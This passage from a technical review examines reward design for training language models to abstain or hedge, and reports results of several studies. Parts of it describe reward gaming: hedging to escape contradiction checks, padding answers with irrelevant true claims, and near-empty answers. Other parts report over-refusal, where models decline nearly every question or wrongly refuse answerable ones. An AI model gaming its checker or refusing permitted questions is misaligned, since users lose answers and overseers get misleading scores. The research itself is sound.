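The version with b = 1 throughout limits the penalty from the start and has the right guessing threshold in theory, but the model barely learned to follow the stated threshold. He and colleagues suggest that the smaller rewards give too weak a signal. This may be right, but it isn't a full explanation, because the rewards still carry some information about the threshold. Even at b = 1, the gap in reward between a wrong answer and an abstention grows from 0.1 to 0.9 as the threshold rises.

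At the other extreme, b = 0 leaves the penalty at full size. It did better than the rising schedule on shortfall and score, and worse only on accuracy when the model must answer. The researchers chose the schedule because they prioritised that accuracy, but its advantage is less than one percentage point and they trained each version only once. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, where accuracy was 19.8 per cent with the schedule and 16.3 per cent with b = 0. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem.

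The unlimited penalty may have done so well because the researchers trained only with thresholds up to 0.9, which kept the penalty at 9 or less. Wu and colleagues drew thresholds up to 1, which makes the average penalty infinite. The range of thresholds may therefore matter as much as the value of b.

The score is also a poor measure of whether a model follows the stated threshold. The version with b = 1 barely follows it, yet achieves about four fifths of the schedule's improvement over the right-or-wrong reward. Most of that improvement therefore seems to come from learning to abstain on hard questions at all, rather than from adjusting to the threshold.

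### When to divide by the standard deviation

Removing the division isn't always an improvement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep it in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, where they train models to answer questions about aerial images. Their reward combines accuracy with several other measures, and they want to compare answers to the same question without giving more weight to questions whose rewards are on a larger scale. In RLEC, the scale of the rewards carries the stated threshold, so dividing it out would defeat the purpose.

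Stretching is also less likely to cause problems when rewards are reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, because the division had been magnifying the noise. Removing it made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. He and colleagues also found little difference for their right-or-wrong baseline, which averaged 47.3 per cent with the division and 47.1 per cent without it.

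*TRiMS* (2026), a method for shortening models' reasoning, subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the training batch, which covers many prompts. A penalty of 9 then still has a larger effect than a penalty of 0.11, and the overall size of the updates stays steady. But one reward of −999 would shrink the advantages of every other prompt in the batch, so this approach also needs a limit on the largest penalties.

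## Gaps and inventions in transcripts and long factual answers

When a model transcribing a damaged page reaches an illegible letter, it can leave a blank or write a letter that would make sense. It has the same choice when completing the shop's discount line. Long factual answers are harder to score because there is no single right text to compare them with. For example, two good biographies of the same person may contain quite different facts.

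### Blanks in damaged documents

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to read identity cards, receipts and invoices that were partly blurred or covered. They also built a 400-question test of this skill, KIE-HVQA. A correct answer includes every character that a person could recognise, even if it is damaged, and has a space for each character that nobody could.

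Their example is the word "Beautiful" with the *t* and the *i* covered up. The target is "Beau", two spaces and "ful". The reward is based on the similarity

$$1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

where replacing one character with another counts as one edit. With an underscore for each space, some possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | Edits | Similarity |
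|---|---|---|
| `Beau__ful` (the target) | 0 | 1.00 |
| `Beaut_ful` (one letter invented) | 1 | 0.89 |
| `Bea___ful` (one legible letter left blank) | 1 | 0.89 |
| `Beautiful` (both gaps filled) | 2 | 0.78 |
| `Beauful` (gap not marked) | 2 | 0.78 |

The formula deducts the same amount for inventing a letter as for blanking a legible one. Gaps score better than inventions only because the target has spaces where the page is illegible. "Beautiful" therefore loses 0.22, even though it is the word originally printed. The unmarked gap loses just as much, whereas under the APC reward, dropping the placeholder symbol can slightly raise the score.

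The full reward is a weighted sum of three such similarities, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. The paper doesn't give the weights, so an error in the unclear characters may count for more or less than the same error in the clear ones. It also describes a factor based on character counts, but defines it only loosely.

Under this reward, a model should not leave a blank just because it is unsure. Suppose a person can read a smudged letter, so the target contains it, but the model gives *c* and *e* a 50% chance each. Guessing either letter is better than leaving a space, which is never right. A space is the best choice only when the target is more likely to have a space there than any particular letter. The blank therefore marks text lost from the page, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty.

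He, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on worked examples, then trained it with GRPO using all or part of the reward. The scores below measure similarity out of 100.

| Training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 |
| GRPO, reward for clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
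| GRPO, all rewards | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

The model rewarded only for clear characters scored 44.15 on unclear ones, compared with 61.34 for the model trained with the full reward. Its score was also 13 points below the fine-tuned model's. If the GRPO runs all started from that fine-tuned model, as seems likely, a reward that ignored the damaged parts made the model worse at them. The full reward gave the best result even on clear characters.

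As with placeholders in code, most of the improvement seems to come from fine-tuning. The average of the three scores is 21.53 for the untrained model, 52.20 after fine-tuning and 58.05 after GRPO. The untrained score is doubtful, however, because the paper reports identical scores for its smallest and largest Qwen models. The similarity scores also don't distinguish invented letters from needless blanks, so it is unclear which the training reduced.

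### Rewriting text that is legible

Transcription models also change text that is clear. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5 per cent of the characters in 1,455 documents and printed the results cleanly. One kind of alteration scrambled the inner letters of a word, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". They asked 15 systems to extract the text.

Traditional character-recognition programs and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never changed a scrambled English word back to its normal spelling. Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27 per cent of the words, and olmOCR-2-7B, which specialises in documents, for 59 per cent. Scrambling some words also caused errors in others. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unscrambled words rose to as much as 7.3 times its level on the original pages.

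The prompt in that test didn't ask the models to preserve mistakes. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 175 documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship, using a prompt that explicitly told them to preserve the spelling, not to invent missing text and to write `[ilegible]` for anything unreadable. The models still corrected some spellings, added text and replaced words with others that fitted the context.

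Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect these faults. The best model's median character error rate was 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for the best traditional program. But a wrong name may change only a few characters, and in an archive that supports human rights investigations, that mistake can identify the wrong person.

A reward based on page-wide similarity also barely penalises single-word errors. An English page in the test by Lee and colleagues has about 3,500 characters, including about 44 scrambled words with roughly four changed characters each. Restoring one of those words to its usual spelling lowers the page's similarity by only about 0.001.

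*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second measure to the reward for pages with altered words, the share of those words that the output reproduces exactly. On the page just described, restoring one altered word to its original form would lower this share by 0.023, about 20 times as much as it would lower the similarity.

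The test used 500 pages of academic papers with corrupted characters. A model with 2 billion parameters reproduced 4 per cent of the altered words before training, 38 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 51 per cent after GRPO with this reward. The figure rose to 60 per cent with extra guidance during training from a teacher model given the correct text. The model's score on general document reading also rose, from 80 to 91. This is good evidence that a reward can reduce rewriting, although the model still got two in five altered words wrong.

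### A threshold for each claim

A long answer contains many claims. If a model is unsure of one, it can state it anyway, leave it out, or hedge it, for example by writing that someone was "probably" born in 1950.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use a reward that leads to a simple rule for when to state a claim. Their model first lists the claims it intends to make, and a checker compares each one with evidence from the web. The reward for N claims is

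$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if it is not, and ε is a constant, set to 0.6. A correct claim therefore earns 0.4, a wrong one −0.6 and a dropped one nothing. A claim with probability p of being correct adds p − 0.6 on average, so the model should state it only if p is above 0.6. This is the guessing threshold from earlier, now applied to each claim separately. It corresponds to a penalty of 1.5 for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1.

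If ε were 0, any claim with some chance of being right would be worth adding. If ε were 1, a correct claim would earn nothing and a wrong one would lose a point, so the model could never gain by making a claim. Liu and Wang tried several values and found that 0.6 gave the best balance between accuracy and recall, the share of expected facts that the answers contained. At 1.0, the model became too cautious and recall fell, as expected from the formula.

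The reward itself raised accuracy modestly, from 82.5 to 84.4 per cent on FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, and from 64.7 to 65.9 per cent on biographies. An earlier stage, which trained the model to attach an accurate confidence to each claim, had a larger effect, raising accuracy on biographies by 15.5 points.

An answer that breaks the required format or strays from the question gets a fixed reward of −1. A valid answer with ten claims, only four of them correct, gets a lower reward of 4 − 6 = −2. A model can avoid such losses by dropping doubtful claims, but until it learns to do so, the reward may encourage invalid answers on difficult questions.

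### Rewarding precision

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are supported by evidence. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined it with two other measures:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu J$$

T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those that the checker finds support for. J is 1 if another language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. A malformed answer gets −1.

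The first term is close to precision, but the extra 1 in the denominator favours longer answers. A single supported claim earns 0.50 and ten supported claims earn 0.91. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported raises this term on average if

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2} > \frac{F}{T+1}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

The threshold for the next claim therefore equals the score of the answer so far. If 15 of 30 claims are supported, another is worth adding if its probability of being supported is above 0.48. If all of the first ten claims are supported, the threshold is 0.91. This scoring can discourage adding a claim that is probably right to an accurate answer, and it leaves more room for guesses in a poor one. Liu and Wang use a reward that has the same threshold for every claim.

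Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
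| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points. The answers also contained more supported claims than before, but their win rate fell to 43.5 per cent because some of those claims were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had little information about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

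The detail term seems to have made this worse. With a weight of only 0.01, supported claims rose from 30.0 to 38.3 and the win rate fell to 36.9 per cent. These changes are surprisingly large, because for an answer with 29 supported claims out of 40, this weight lowers the threshold for another claim only from 0.71 to 0.70. Part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. At a weight of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 0.62, and the model trained with that weight made more claims, both supported and unsupported.

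The relevance term was more useful. Adding it to precision alone raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 per cent and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The researchers chose this version, with no detail term, as their main model.

### A reproduction with less training

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this result and those of four other methods. They started from the same Llama model but trained it for only 400 steps, 11 per cent of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

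| Before → after training | Published | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Precision, factual instructions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims, factual instructions | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The gains in precision were 1.1 and 2.8 points, roughly a tenth of the published ones. Since the model had about a tenth of the training, this doesn't refute the original result. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The fall in supported claims is harder to explain by short training alone, because answers in the original experiment grew longer early on. The first reproduction run also left out the relevance term, but a second run that included it gave similar results.

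In the reproduction, Amatya and colleagues found that about two fifths of long answers contained claims that were true but didn't address the prompt, and answers with more of these claims tended to earn a higher reward. The same was true of every method that produced long answers, so the reward didn't necessarily cause the padding, but it did little to discourage it. The relevance term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

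A model can also reach high precision by saying very little. FAITH, another of the five methods, was trained on short questions, and its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. It had the highest precision of any method on biographies but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer.

The automatic checker makes mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was correct on 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. A reward based on the checker therefore penalises some well-supported claims as invented.

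Such mistakes raise the guessing threshold. Suppose a checker accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. Under the reward with ε = 0.6, a claim with probability p of being true adds 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) − 0.6 on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.73.

A narrow source of evidence is even worse. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article, which supported only two fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. If a checker accepted only 40 per cent of true claims, even a claim that was certainly true would lose 0.2 on average. A model trained with that checker would score best by saying nothing, or by saying only things that are easy to look up.

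### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward, called Binary RAR. A checking model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages. The answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a one-claim answer earns 0.95 on average and a ten-claim answer earns 0.60. "I don't know" always earns 1 if the checker makes no mistake. Adding a claim can never raise the reward, so the guessing threshold is 1 based on the reward alone.

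The share of incorrect claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 39 per cent. The trained models kept nearly as many correct claims as before, although one would expect the training to produce very short answers. The KL penalty probably helps explain this by keeping the model close to its starting version.

In theory, a KL penalty and a two-valued reward together preserve the relative frequencies of all the answers that earn 1. Suppose that for one prompt the starting model writes a detailed answer 90 per cent of the time and a short one 10 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of the detailed answers and 95 per cent of the short ones pass, then passing detailed answers make up 27 per cent of all outputs and passing short ones make up 9.5 per cent. If training removed only the failures, the share of short answers would rise from 10 to 26 per cent, and most answers would still be detailed.

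With a graded reward and a weak KL penalty, training keeps favouring the highest-scoring answers, even when the differences in score come from style or from the checker's errors. This may be why Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a graded factuality reward lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, by 22.8 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the all-or-nothing reward.

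That comparison needs caution. The researchers stopped training when any general ability fell by more than 10 per cent, but the loss of 22.8 per cent is well past that threshold, so the rule may not have limited losses equally in both models. The graded reward also appears to have measured only factuality, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found so useful.

Because binary RAR looks only for contradictions, it avoids penalising true claims that are hard to verify, but it can miss invented claims about poorly documented subjects. If a model invents a birthday for an obscure person and none of the retrieved pages mentions one, the answer can still earn a reward of 1. A checker that requires support would reject the same claim.

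### Precision multiplied by coverage

Completeness is easier to reward when there is a list of facts the answer should contain. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, took such lists from human operators' replies to customers when they trained an agent to answer questions about a company's referral programme.

The operators could see records that the agent could not. The agent's own sources fully supported only 75 per cent of the 8,680 factual claims in the operators' replies. The other claims may well be true, but the researchers left them out of the lists because an agent that repeated them would be stating things it had no evidence for.

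The first experiments compared several rewards. Precision here is the share of the agent's claims supported by evidence it had retrieved. Coverage, which earlier meant how often a model gives concrete content, here means the share of the operator's claims that the agent included. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

| Reward | Text answers flagged for hallucination | Replies that met the customer's need |
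|---|---|---|
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Coverage of supported claims | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Coverage of all the operator's claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| F1 with supported claims | 32.5% | 68.3% |
| F1 with all the operator's claims | 39.1% | 72.6% |

Coverage alone does not penalise unsupported claims, and at least three quarters of the answers contained them. Precision alone produced the fewest such answers, but it also met the fewest customers' needs. Leaving the unsupported operator claims out of the target reduced hallucination in both comparisons, but the replies again met customers' needs somewhat less well.

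The later version multiplies precision by a coverage term:

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where p is precision and c is coverage. Suppose the list has five claims and the agent is sure of four. If it leaves out the fifth, it earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If it guesses the fifth and is wrong, precision also falls to 0.8 and the reward is 0.69. A correct guess earns 1. The guessing threshold is therefore

$$\frac{0.86 - 0.69}{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.55$$

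The same calculation for F1 gives 0.44, so the new formula should make the agent more cautious. With the rest of the reward unchanged, the switch reduced flagged answers from 17.2 to 12.3 per cent. The share of replies that met the customer's need rose from 59.1 to 60.5 per cent.

The final reward also includes a bonus for consulting the right documents and penalties for recurring mistakes, such as confusing an invitation's sender with its recipient. With these changes, 8.6 per cent of answers were flagged, compared with 13.6 per cent for a model fine-tuned on examples. The fine-tuned model met the customer's need more often, in 80.4 per cent of cases compared with 71.5 per cent, but gave fewer text answers.

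Human reviewers confirmed the difference in live conversations, finding unsupported claims in 5.0 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and 0.6 per cent of the other model's. In a randomised test, the new agent closed 81 per cent of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63 per cent for the company's older scripted bot. That test compared entire systems, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

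### What a short, safe answer earns

The table compares the rewards on one question. Suppose a full answer has ten claims, and the checker makes no mistakes and finds a contradiction for every wrong claim. The table leaves out the detail and relevance terms, bonuses and other penalties. The rewards have different scales, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Reward | No claims | 1 correct | 8 correct | 8 correct, 2 wrong | 10 correct |
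|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Correct minus 0.6, per claim | 0 or −1 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| All or nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision times coverage | up to 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Under plain precision and the all-or-nothing reward, a single safe claim earns as much as a complete answer. Under F/(T + 1), it earns just over half as much, but most of the incentive for completeness comes from the first few claims, and going from eight correct claims to ten adds only 0.02. Under the per-claim reward, the single claim earns a tenth of the full amount, and each further correct claim adds another tenth.

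The reward for customer support lies in between. The single claim gets 0.37, and each missing claim lowers the reward by 0.07. A reply with no factual claims gets at most 0.18, because the researchers cap its precision at 0.6. When the agent can't answer the request, however, they count an honest refusal as covering at least half the list, which raises the reward to as much as 0.39 if the refusal makes no claims and 0.65 if it includes supported ones. Without this exception, an agent with no relevant evidence would have little reason to admit it.

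In every row, eight correct claims receive a higher reward than the same eight with two wrong ones added. All five rewards therefore distinguish omission from invention, though none of them indicates where something was omitted.

### Hedged claims

Unlike a dropped claim, a hedge shows the reader where the doubt lies. None of these formulas scores hedges separately, so the reward for a hedged claim depends on how the checker treats words such as "probably". If the checker ignores the word, a hedged claim earns the same reward as a plain one. If it skips hedged claims, hedging a claim earns the same as dropping it. If it accepts any hedged claim that could be true, a model can improve its score by hedging everything. The all-or-nothing reward is especially easy to exploit this way, because a statement that somebody "may have been" born in 1950 is hard to contradict.

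A designer can avoid this by giving hedged claims their own rewards. Suppose a plain claim earns 0.4 if correct and −0.6 if wrong, as before, and a hedged one earns 0.2 if correct and −0.1 if wrong. For a claim with probability p of being correct, the average reward is p − 0.6 for stating it plainly, 0.3p − 0.1 for hedging it and 0 for dropping it. The model should therefore drop the claim when p is below 0.33, hedge it when p is between 0.33 and 0.71, and state it plainly when p is higher.

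If the model hedges too much, the designer can subtract a small penalty for every hedge:

| Penalty per hedge | Drop if p is below | Hedge if p is between | State if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.08 or more | 0.60 | never | 0.60 |

The penalty makes the model drop some claims it would have hedged and state others without qualification. A penalty of 0.08, a fifth of the reward for a correct claim, is enough to make hedging pointless. A gentler option is to penalise hedges only after the first few in each answer. The model would then do best to use the unpenalised hedges on claims with a probability near 0.6, where hedging adds the most reward over stating or dropping the claim.

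## Rewarding "I don't know" for whole answers

When a model can only answer a question or decline it, the reward has to score just right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so its designers don't have to decide how much a near miss or a missing claim is worth. This is the simplest form of the choice between guessing and leaving a gap, and the one researchers have tested most. Similar rewards have cut errors sharply in some experiments and taught the model to decline every question in others.

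### Rewards of 1, 0 and −1

Wei and colleagues call their method TruthRL. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. They tested the models both with retrieved documents to read and from memory alone. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Model | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
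|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | Untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Right or wrong only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | 1, 0 and −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama, from memory | Untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | 1, 0 and −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | Untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Right or wrong only | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
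| | 1, 0 and −1 | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen, from memory | Untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Right or wrong only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | 1, 0 and −1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Compared with that reward, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 58 points. With a guessing threshold of 0.5, giving up one right answer is worthwhile if it avoids more than one wrong answer, and the three-valued reward avoided at least three for each right answer lost.

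Compared with the untrained models, the method lost only a few right answers, and Llama with documents even gained some. The method looks worse compared with the right-or-wrong rows, where the models learned to get more questions right, because it misses part of that improvement.

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, using Llama with documents on CRAG. The thresholds follow from the formula given earlier.

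| Reward for abstaining | Guessing threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones. That score deducts one point for each error, as the middle row's reward does, so the comparison favours the middle row. If each error lost three points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, the bottom row would do best, with 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the middle row. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

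### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead varied L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Using their method, Reinforced Hesitation, they trained six copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with L set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The task was to solve logic puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie, by working out who is who. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that the size of the penalty could make a difference.

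With no penalty, the model solved about 85 per cent of the puzzles and got the other 15 per cent wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5 per cent and abstained on 19.5 per cent. The researchers reported an error rate below 2 per cent, but their other figures for this model suggest 3 or 4 per cent. With a penalty of 5, it solved about 66 per cent and got fewer than 1 per cent wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the harder ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they could not solve.

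The model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle, which earned it 0 points. Training had failed to find a much better policy. The model trained with a penalty of 5 made so few errors that it would have averaged 0.55 points per puzzle even under the penalty of 20.

A limit on answer length may have contributed. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens lost one and a half times the penalty, and about 40 per cent of answers were that long at the start of training. At a penalty of 20, each lost 30 points, while "I don't know" was short and safe. The model trained with a penalty of 10 came close to the same result. It was abstaining on about 90 per cent of puzzles by step 80, then recovered and settled at about 40 per cent.

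Mohamadi and colleagues also found that asking again after an abstention recovers many of the right answers lost to caution, though it takes more computing. When they gave the penalty-1 model the same puzzle again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, the share it solved rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. It needed no more than four attempts to pass the 85 per cent solved by the model that always answers. Errors also rose, but stayed below 8 per cent.

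Telling a model about the penalty achieved much less than training. The researchers gave eleven leading models of 2025 the option to abstain and told them the penalty, which ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1 per cent of questions, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 did respond to stated penalties, though not enough.

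### Raising the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. They used medical exam questions with four options and added "I don't know" as a fifth. Their models were Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B.

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: no answer | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: no answer |
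|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of picking the right option at random, so abstaining never earns a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model abstained. Both abstained more as the reward rose, and Granite's abstention rate went from 7 to 78 per cent in a single step.

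Granite abstained on every question at a reward of 0.3, which was close to the best it could do, even though it resembles the failure in the logic puzzles. It gets fewer than half of these questions right, and the threshold for answering is 0.65. The version trained with a reward of 0 answered only about a fifth of the questions and chose them fairly well, yet it would have averaged just 0.32 under the higher reward, compared with 0.30 for abstaining on everything. A model that is seldom right, and can't reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones, has little to gain from answering under a strict threshold.

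Qwen's results are less encouraging than the researchers' description of a tunable trade-off. With a reward of 0, its share of right answers was about ten points lower than the untrained model's, and it made just as many errors. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance could account for much of this, but nothing in the table shows that the reward helped Qwen at that setting. Its errors fell well below the untrained level only at a reward of 0.3, where they dropped from 27 to 10 per cent and right answers fell by 17 points.

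On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward for saying it had nothing to reinforce. After training with that reward set to −0.25, the model got 66 per cent right and 34 per cent wrong, and never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30 per cent of the answers with "I don't know", and followed this with reinforcement learning at a reward of −0.5. It then got 35 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. The untrained model had got 46 per cent right and 54 per cent wrong, so errors fell by about half while right answers fell by 11 percentage points. Compared with the model trained without the extra examples, right answers fell by 31 points and errors by only 8.

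### Where fixed rewards failed

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tested the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 on Natural Questions, a large set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. They used the same two models as Wei and colleagues, and the last row of the table shows their own method.

| Reward in training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: no answer | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: no answer |
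|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right or wrong only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The three-valued reward cut Llama's errors to 11.5 per cent, but Llama answered only 34.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 56.3 per cent under the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen abstained on 83 per cent of the questions. Wei and colleagues trained their Llama on CRAG with the same three reward values, and when tested on Natural Questions from memory, it got 43.8 per cent right and 30.9 per cent wrong. The reward values alone therefore don't determine how cautious a model becomes. The number of questions per training update also seems to matter. With 64, the smallest number Gao and colleagues tried, Llama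 quickly began abstaining on every question and stopped learning.

The most extreme failure was in a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before it answers. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for refusing. With those values, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance of being right is above 5 per cent, but the model refused 99.9 per cent of the questions. When the reward for refusing was 0, the same model learned to answer 49 per cent correctly, so by refusing it got about 0.05 points per question when it could have got about 0.49.

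Fine-tuning the model beforehand on 5,000 worked examples of searches by a stronger model made it much more robust to the refusal reward. With a reward of 0.2, it still answered three quarters of the questions and got 48.8 per cent right overall.

Excessive refusal also occurs with other training methods. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) used PPO, an older method that estimates the expected reward instead of comparing a group of outputs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to answer from supplied documents and to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. Correct refusals rose from 63 to 95 per cent, but wrongful refusals, where the documents contained the answer, also rose, from 9.9 to 35.9 per cent.

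Wrongful refusals rose most on unfamiliar material. They rose from 7 to 11 per cent on the set of questions used in training, but from 9 to 64 per cent on a set that needs unstated reasoning steps. Adding a reward for reasoning that was more relevant to the question than any single document lowered the average rate of wrongful refusals to 28.2 per cent, still nearly three times the untrained level.

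### Why abstention spreads early in training

Gao and colleagues looked for the cause by sorting the groups of sampled answers by what they contained. Most groups that contained both abstentions and attempts had no right answer. In such a group, abstaining always looks better than answering, because every attempt was wrong.

If a group has seven wrong answers and one abstention, normalisation gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.38. As in any group with only two reward values, the size of the gap between the rewards doesn't affect these advantages. This probably explains how a reward as small as 0.05 could have such a large effect on the search agent.

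Such groups are common even for questions that the model sometimes gets right. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 43 per cent chance that eight attempts will all fail.

The model usually gets these questions wrong, but it could still learn to answer many of them, and encouraging abstention can prevent that. The right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's share of right answers by 18 points, and a model that has stopped attempting those questions can't make that progress. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so making "I don't know" more probable on hard questions can make it more probable on easy ones too. Once every output in a group is an abstention, the model learns nothing from that group. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap", and the next section describes Che and colleagues' mathematical explanation of it.

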